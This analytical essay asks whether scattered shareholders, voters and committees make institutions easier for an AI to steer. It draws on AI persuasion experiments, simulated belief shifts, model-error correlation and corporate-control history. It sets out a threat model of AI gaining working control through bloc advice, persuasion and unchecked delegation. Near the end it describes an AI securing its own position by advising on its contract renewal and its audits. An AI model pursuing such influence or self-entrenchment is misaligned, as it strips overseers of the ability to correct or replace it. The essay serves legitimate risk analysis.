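A political belief is harder to give up than a description of a shape. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulated online discussions in which 80 AI agents argued against the majority view of 200 "human-like" participants. The 200 were also language models, which the researchers had given profiles of real Reddit users, so the study did not test whether people would change their minds.

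After 50 rounds, 35 percent of simulated users opposed capitalism, compared with 2 percent when the 80 agents were absent. Opposition to abortion rose from 7.5 to 20 percent, but opposition to feminism rose only from zero to 0.5 percent. He and colleagues suggest that a strong consensus on feminism limited the change. Their figures do not fit this well, because without the agents, support was higher for capitalism (89 percent) than for feminism (80 percent).

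The simulation has something like a critical mass. On abortion, 20 agents had no detectable effect, while 40 (about 17 percent of all participants) began to have one. But in another run, with 50 simulated users, a single agent whose posts everyone saw raised opposition from 10 to 43 percent. A message's reach seems to matter at least as much as the number of agents sending it.

The profiles made the simulated users' stances more realistic, but a model that matches a person's past posts may not respond to an argument as that person would. Language models may be easier or harder to persuade than people. The study is therefore more useful for suggesting experiments with real people than for estimating how many people AI agents could persuade.

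### From naming a shape to running an institution

In the naming and description games, players gain only by matching. The games are a reasonable model when everyone has to use the same form, code or term and the choice is fairly arbitrary, as it often is. They fit a board of 12 people around a table less well than a ministry where many officials exchange drafts. They are a poor model of a decision to merge with a competitor or close a hospital, where one answer may be much better than another and people can give reasons for it.

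Sometimes people gain by differing from others. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, put 240 people into 24 groups with AI agents and had each player choose between two roads, where the more crowded road was slower. In some of the experiments, players received a tip naming the emptier road and a warning that many others would probably follow the tip. Groups of only GPT agents then crowded onto the other road. In the mixed groups, people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and five people, journeys averaged 80 minutes for the agents and 44 for the people. People did not follow a large and fairly uniform set of agents when doing so meant a slower journey.

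The games also leave out rank. Centola's players were anonymous equals, so the confederates could change the convention only by repetition, and nobody could tell that they were acting together. Colleagues in an institution know each other and would probably notice if a quarter of them suddenly began to insist on the same new phrase. A minister or chief executive can decide the convention with one instruction, which might make it harder for a minority to change, or much easier if that person belongs to the minority.

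On a 12-member board, 25 percent is three directors, the number of seats Engine No. 1 won at ExxonMobil. Three directors who never change their minds have only three votes, and the naming game gives no reason to expect the other nine to follow them on a question the nine care about. The three could more plausibly change how the board talks about a problem, including which options its papers normally list. That can affect a later vote, although none of these experiments measured this.

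## Whether scattered decision-makers make institutions easier for an AI to steer

Rockefeller kept control of Standard Oil of Indiana with 14.5 percent of its shares, proxy advisers move votes without owning any, and a small committed group can sometimes change how everyone else talks. Each had an advantage because the other people involved were scattered. An AI system might have the same advantage. The argument that it could runs as follows:

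1. Many institutional decisions depend on scattered people who pay little attention to them.
2. A united bloc can therefore win with far less than half of the votes.
3. Copies of one AI, or many people who take its advice, can act as a bloc.
4. This influence can grow for a long time without anyone contesting it.
5. So an AI could have effective control of an institution well before it did any visible harm.

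This worry resembles a better-known one, raised by Kulveit and colleagues in 2025, that humanity could lose its influence gradually, without any AI suddenly seizing power. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises and criticises their scenario. In it, AI systems replace human workers, take over economic decisions, fill the culture with their own content and end up governing a state where citizens no longer have a real say. People lose influence largely because nobody needs them any more. The argument from working control assumes less, because an AI could steer an institution even if workers kept their jobs and shareholders their votes, as long as enough of them stopped checking the advice they followed.

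Scattered, inattentive decision-makers are common in some institutions and rare in others. Individual American shareholders usually vote about 30 percent of their shares, and 57 addresses took part in the Compound vote of July 2024. But in almost all the British companies Leech studied, six shareholders acting together could have controlled the outcome, and a minister or chief executive settles many questions alone. The argument that scattered decision-makers make an institution easier to steer applies best to shareholder votes, membership organisations and low-turnout elections. It applies less to hospitals, which seldom put decisions to anything like an electorate.

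### One decider, many deciders and a shared adviser

Spreading a decision among many people can protect an institution if an AI has to convince each of them separately. Suppose an AI is promoting a proposal that everyone would otherwise reject, and it has a 30 percent chance of convincing any one person. If a single official decides, the AI succeeds 30 percent of the time. If a committee of 11 decides by majority, the AI has to convince at least six members separately, and its chance falls to about 8 percent. With 101 members, it falls to about 1 in 75,000.

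If 100 people are each equally likely to vote either way, and a bloc of 30 more votes as the AI recommends, the bloc decides the outcome 99.7 percent of the time by Penrose's calculation. In this case, scattered votes make the institution easier for the AI to steer. The effect is much weaker if the other voters have a view of their own, and if they lean 65 to 35 against the AI's position, the bloc wins only half the time.

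The results differ because the committee members the AI has not convinced all vote no, while half of the unconvinced people in the larger group vote the AI's way anyway. If the committee's unconvinced members also split evenly, each member has a 65 percent chance of voting the AI's way, and adding members helps the AI. The table shows the AI's chance of winning.

| How the AI gains support | 1 decider | 11 deciders | 101 deciders |
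|---|---|---|---|
| Convinces people separately, and the rest vote no | 30% | 8% | 0.001% |
| Convinces people separately, and the rest split evenly | 65% | 85% | 99.9% |
| Convinces everyone or no one, and they vote no if unconvinced | 30% | 30% | 30% |

An AI that convinces 30 percent of people can expect a majority if about 29 percent of the others already agree with it. Adding more deciders makes its victory more certain above that level and its defeat more certain below it. Spreading a decision among many people therefore protects well against a proposal that almost everyone dislikes, but gives no protection when most people have no strong view.

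Having more members doesn't make a committee harder to sway if they all rely on the same AI. If the AI convinces either all 11 members or none, its chance of swaying the committee returns to 30 percent, the same as for one official. The chance is also 30 percent if only six members share the AI, because six is a majority. Even if only three share it and the AI has to convince the other eight separately, its chance is about 14 percent, nearly twice what it would be without any sharing.

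Sharing an adviser is sometimes safer. If the AI had a 70 percent chance of convincing each of the 11 members, it would win 92 percent of the time if they judged its advice separately, but only 70 percent of the time if they all accepted or rejected it together.

All these figures are for a single attempt. Suppose an AI can present its proposal at up to five meetings, with a fresh 30 percent chance of convincing each person each time. If the decision is hard to undo, the AI needs only one approval. Its chance of getting at least one is 83 percent with a lone official or a committee whose members rely on the same advice, and 33 percent with 11 members who judge separately.

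### How easily an AI can persuade people

The 30 percent in these examples is arbitrary, but recent experiments suggest that an AI can sometimes do better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain discussed policy questions by text with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included world champion debaters and professional canvassers, who competed for cash prizes. Among participants who initially opposed the position being argued, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

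On a committee of 11 such opponents, an AI with a 48 percent success rate would win a majority about 45 percent of the time, compared with 3 to 13 percent for human persuaders. The AI is at most twice as likely as a human to persuade each person, but at least three times as likely to win over the committee. This calculation assumes directors are as easy to persuade as the survey participants, who were discussing a public issue with a stranger and heard nobody argue the other side. Directors with a personal stake in the decision would probably be harder to move.

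The AI's advantage came largely from the amount of information it provided. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An institution might therefore remove much of the advantage by limiting how much anyone can submit before a decision.

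The AI's average effect on participants' attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again 5 to 10 months later. A conversation the day before a vote therefore influences voters much more than one a year earlier.

People seem easier to persuade on subjects they know little about, which supports the argument's emphasis on inattention. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a 2024 American experiment in which supporters of Kamala Harris moved almost four points out of 100 towards Donald Trump after a six-minute chat with a bot promoting him. According to Scientific American, the largest shift in this research was on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, and people less informed about politics were the most persuadable. Most shareholder proposals resemble the ballot measure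 more than a presidential election.

But inattentive people are also hard to reach. Someone who throws away a proxy form is unlikely to spend 15 minutes discussing it with a chatbot. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) paid people to talk to an AI about real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The researchers suggest that outside a paid survey, the main obstacle may be getting people to engage at all.

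The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Getting people to act on an opinion they already hold, which is mostly what the AI did, could be enough to change the result of a low-turnout vote. Suppose 400 of 1,000 voters favour the AI's position and 600 oppose it. If 30 percent of each group votes, the AI's side loses by 180 to 120. If the AI talked to all 400 supporters and raised their turnout by 19.7 percentage points, its side would win by 199 to 180 without changing anyone's mind. The AI would need to reach more than 300 of those supporters to win, even if nobody mobilised the other side.

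An AI does not have to reach people who bring their decisions to it themselves. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) defines delegation as adopting an AI's recommendation in a decision that matters, with little checking or comparison. Asking an AI for background information does not count. The paper cites growing evidence that people consult AI about health, law, money and personal problems, but most of the studies measure willingness or self-reported use. It concludes that there is too little evidence to say how widespread delegation is.

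Researchers have shown that AI can persuade people, but they know much less about how many people in institutions act on its advice without checking it, which is the largest gap in the argument. JPMorgan, for example, uses AI recommendations in its share voting, but public accounts of the system do not include how often its portfolio managers reject them.

### Whether users of the same AI form a bloc

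People who consult the same AI may still make different decisions. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno expect shared advice to make decisions more alike when there are few suppliers, models give similar answers and people act on what they read. Varied prompts, personalised systems and distrust of algorithms would weaken the effect.

Using models from different companies may add less variety than expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. The paper suggests that overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar designs may explain this.

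But part of this correlation comes from how the study measures error, which is as the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. Every forecaster's error is therefore zero or negative when the answer is yes, and zero or positive when it is no. Two forecasters who put every question close to 50 percent would have almost perfectly correlated errors, even if their small departures from 50 percent were unrelated.

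*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a broader criticism. Whether models agree "too much" depends on how often independent models would be expected to agree, and simple estimates ignore how hard the questions are. Suppose two models each get 95 percent of easy questions and 55 percent of hard ones right, with equal numbers of both. Each is right 75 percent of the time, so the simple estimate is that both will be right or both wrong on 62.5 percent of the questions. The actual figure would be 70.5 percent, even if the models had no influence on each other and shared no source of error except finding the same questions hard.

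A model has influence only when its advice changes what people do, so the reason for the agreement matters when judging an AI's power. If every model recommends the same candidate because she is clearly the best, most voters would have chosen her anyway.

Shared advice can change people's decisions, but it gives someone control only if they can choose its direction. In the mixed groups that Chen and colleagues studied, AI agents drew people towards their own wording, but nobody had decided that the group should say "triangle" instead of "rabbit". A bias like this could lead an institution to outcomes its members did not want without anyone being in charge.

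Copies of a model may also work for people who want different things. If both sides in a takeover use the same model, each side's copy will argue for its own client, and much of the influence will cancel out. To steer an institution toward its own aim, an AI would have to pursue that aim consistently across many separate conversations with users who had asked for something else. The persuasion experiments do not test whether an AI would do this, because the researchers told it which position to promote.

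The company that supplies the model has a simpler way to direct the bloc. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if both sides in a contest have access to the best AI, its developer could tilt the outcome by choosing which positions the model will argue for. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, quotes one who worried about people delegating key decisions to the same tools from the top two AI companies, which the expert thought would increase the influence of the companies' owners. The AI would then resemble the proxy machinery at Standard Oil of Indiana, which gave an advantage to whoever ran it.

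*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, reaches a similar conclusion by another route. It argues that the most convincing versions of their scenario either depend on AI whose aims differ from people's or end with a few people holding most of the power. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is always bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that shared their aims might serve them better than they would serve themselves. Even if scattered decision-makers do make an institution easier for an AI to steer, there is still the question of whose aims the AI would serve.

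### Whether anyone would contest the influence

Working control is most secure when nobody thinks of challenging it. Means observed that outsiders often did not know who controlled a company, and that even its managers might be puzzled by the question. An AI's influence would be even harder to trace, because it owns no shares and does not appear on any list of voters.

An AI's influence can also grow after an institution has tested it and found it safe. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI which can only give advice gains influence as fast as its user stops second-guessing it. A developer may check before launch that no single answer could do much harm, but the harm an answer can do depends on how much users trust it, and their trust changes as they use the system. The paper concludes that an AI's persistence is more dangerous than its intelligence.

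Requiring a person to approve each decision may not prevent this. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that people under pressure can quickly endorse whatever option the machine has produced. People also don't reliably notice when an AI misleads them. In the British persuasion experiments, the proportion of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

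Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. In his view, the scenarios include the feedback that makes AI's influence grow but leave out the feedback that could slow or reverse it. He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and to the screenwriters who demanded protection from AI in 2023. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the workers earlier machines replaced.

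But these protesters could see what they were resisting. An AI that influenced a pension fund's votes for directors would not give anyone such an obvious grievance. At Standard Oil of Indiana, the shareholders' revolt began only after a Senate investigation exposed Stewart's part in the bond scandal. Jedlička's objection is strongest against the job losses in the gradual scenario, and weaker against influence through advice.

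He also expects AI to gain defenders. Employees of AI companies and of firms that depend on AI could form a bloc of "AI-loyalists" who want it to keep expanding. In an open contest, they might side with the AI for the same reason Stewart hoped his 16,000 employee shareholders would side with him.

An AI whose influence depends on going unnoticed might mostly get its way in routine votes and obscure appointments, perhaps for years, but it would risk losing its position if it pushed for something the other voters cared enough about to come to the meeting. At Compound, the Golden Boys' victory lasted only until other voters organised against them.

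A board's record of agreeing with an AI is poor evidence that the AI controls the institution. Suppose the board follows the AI's recommendation on 95 of 100 decisions but would have made the same choice on 92 of those without it. The advice then changed only three decisions, which may be trivial or may include the choice of a new chief executive. To tell whether the AI has control, one would need to know what the board would do if the AI recommended something the members disliked. Nobody learns this while no such disagreement arises, so an AI could have effective control before any harm is visible.

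### One powerful person as an easier target

An AI trying to steer an institution may not need to persuade many people. If it has a 30 percent chance of winning over each person, and everyone it fails to win over opposes it, it is almost four times as likely to win over a single official as a majority of a committee of 11. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes a similar view of whole countries. It guesses that a disaster from badly aligned AI, or an extreme concentration of power among humans, is about ten times as likely as everyone gradually losing power to AI that works as intended.

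AI weakens one of the traditional reasons for concentrating on a single person. A human lobbyist with time for only one long conversation will spend it on the minister. An AI can talk to the minister and every official in the department at little extra cost.

A powerful person also has defences that scattered voters lack, including staff, rival advisers and a strong interest in keeping the job. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises the question of how the leaders of the United States and China, or the heads of the top AI companies, could lose power if truthful AI systems were available to warn them. This objection is good if they have an AI they can trust, but much weaker if the AI meant to warn them is the one gaining influence. The notes include the caveat that badly aligned AI would change the conclusion.

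When many people rely on one model, steering them becomes almost the same task as capturing a single powerful person. Anyone who could secretly change the model's instructions might be able to influence all of its users at once. An institution might keep its 11 directors and voting rules, yet depend on the honesty of one engineer at another company. This shared reliance is a stronger reason for concern than scattered decision-making alone, which often protects an institution.

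Differences between countries would limit how far such influence could spread. Jedlička expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules because their institutions and laws differ so much. A model that advised most American fund managers might have almost no users in a Chinese ministry. This objection applies more strongly to Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, which ends in a global loss of human influence, than to a claim about one company or government.

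### Choosing a board and running daily business

Under Means's test, control is the power to choose the directors, and other people still make most everyday decisions. Rockefeller could remove Stewart, but he did not run the refineries. A bloc of voters following an AI's advice might likewise elect a company's directors without having much immediate effect on its employees' work.

AI systems that work inside an institution could have the opposite kind of influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* discusses a future in which politicians still make the formal decisions, but AI advises them on which laws to pass, drafts the text and explains existing law. Means would have called most of this work management rather than control. The politicians keep control as long as they can understand the advice, reject it and switch to another system, even if they do very little of the work.

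An AI might still control an institution that could no longer operate without it, much as a bank dictates policy to an indebted company in Means's example. The institution's leaders might hesitate to overrule the AI or replace its supplier because they fear what would stop working. The AI would have no votes, and its power would have little to do with how scattered other people's votes were.

### Whether control by an AI can be reversed

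Means thought that working control was legally precarious but very hard to end in a large company with scattered owners. An AI has a weaker legal position than any minority shareholder. Rockefeller needed more than ten months and a costly campaign to remove Stewart, while an institution can normally cancel an AI contract without a vote of its shareholders or members. JPMorgan planned to finish cutting ties with two proxy advisers within a single quarter.

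The practical obstacles are larger. Somebody has to notice the problem, and the institution needs another way to do the work. Jedlička describes how sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others can keep a technology in place even if it is no better than the alternatives. American railways once used more than twenty incompatible track gauges, and the move to a single standard sped up only with the Civil War and the Union's victory. A ministry that had trained its staff and organised its files around one AI would find leaving much more expensive than it might expect from the subscription fee.

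Changing suppliers might not break up the bloc either. If an institution moves everyone from one AI to another, it changes who could steer its members, but they still share an adviser. Similarly, the revolts Means described only handed the proxy committee to new managers. The institution could do more to restore independent judgement by using several advisers, or by having some members decide before they see any AI's recommendation.

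The evidence conflicts on whether opinions recover once an AI's influence stops. A study by He and colleagues tested this by removing its 80 AI agents from a simulated debate about abortion at different points. When the agents left after 10 of the 50 rounds, final opposition to abortion was only about 1 percentage point higher than if they had never taken part. When they left after 30 rounds, it was 5.5 points higher. By then the simulated people seemed to be sustaining the new opinion among themselves.

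Real people in the British persuasion experiments kept only about 14 percent of the AI's original effect after 5 to 10 months. In a separate test, an AI persuaded people to give more to charity, but about four and a half months later the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision. These results are better evidence than He and colleagues' simulation about how long people stay persuaded. They don't test the simulation directly, because the participants had only talked to a persuader, whereas the simulated people also went on debating each other.

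If opinions fade this quickly, an AI has to keep renewing its influence, and ending its access could undo much of the effect within a year. But decisions made in the meantime might last much longer. Shareholders can elect new directors at the next annual meeting, but those directors cannot easily reverse a merger, and a government may find it hard to rebuild a department it has closed.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is optimistic that the process could be reversed, because people would understand a slow problem better as it developed and could use powerful AI to help them respond. This would require visible early signs and trustworthy AI. In its strongest version of the scenario, most people come to prefer AI systems that play down the danger, and the minority who want accurate warnings keeps shrinking.

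*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts a loss of influence as permanent only if people have lost the practical ability to shape important objectives and challenge decisions, and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI or temporary delegation does not meet this definition. An AI's working control of a company would not meet it either, as long as the owners could still find out what was happening and remove the system.

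The paper also describes how people could lose that ability without a catastrophe. Each decision to delegate might be reasonable, but together these decisions could weaken the institutions people would need to challenge AI's decisions or change its role. If an institution relied on an AI's advice about whether to renew the AI's contract, who should audit it and which complaints about it the board should see, the AI would be about as secure in its position as managers who pick their own proxy committee.
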